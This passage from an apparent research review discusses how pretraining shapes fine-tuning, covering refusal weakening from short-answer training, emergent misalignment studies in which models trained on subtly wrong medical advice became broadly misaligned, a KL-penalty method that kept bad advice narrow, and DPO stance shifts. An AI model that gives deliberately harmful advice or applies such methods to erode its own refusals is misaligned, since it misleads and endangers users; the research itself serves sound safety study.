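Examples with large gradients did more damage and left the models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But many of these examples were tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's tendency to write at length. Learning to answer in a word or two could weaken refusals without any special pull from pretraining. Direct evidence for that pull is weak. In the last layer, the gradients of these examples pointed only slightly more toward the pretrained parameters than those of examples with medium gradients,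 and in the middle layers there was no difference.

### When a narrow change is harder than a general one

Earlier training also affects which changes a model learns easily. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on data such as subtly wrong medical advice, and every model they tested became broadly misaligned.

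The researchers then tried to teach the models to give bad medical advice without changing their behaviour on other subjects. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't keep the change narrow, but a KL penalty on changes in those subjects did. Their forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that the resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The models could therefore learn the narrow change, but ordinary training favoured the general one.

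Soligo and colleagues found that the general change reduced the training loss more for the same amount of change in the parameters. It also held up better when they disturbed the parameters, and it had a larger effect on predictions of pretraining text. They suggest that pretraining makes the general change easy to learn, but they ran no pretraining experiments and didn't test whether their measures can predict how other models generalize.

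A comment on the forum post suggests that the loss differs because a narrow change needs a condition, such as "only if the question is medical", which a model that always gives bad advice doesn't need. A model that applies the condition wrongly gives the training answer a very low probability. If this happens on 2 per cent of questions and adds 5 nats each time, the average loss rises by 0.1 nats.

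Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the starting model matters. Its internal activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried 29 learning-rate schedules, and none improved general behaviour without raising the training loss. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of such broad generalization as contested.

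None of these experiments used preference pairs, but they suggest another explanation for DPO's large effect on stances. The pairs with opposite stances favoured the same side on all 11 topics, so one version rewarded support for both abortion and the death penalty. A model could learn this as a single tendency to endorse whatever topic came up. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test a mixture, such as support on five topics and opposition on six, which would require the model to learn separate changes. Changing a model's stance on one topic may therefore be harder than these results suggest, and may require a penalty on changes to its other stances.
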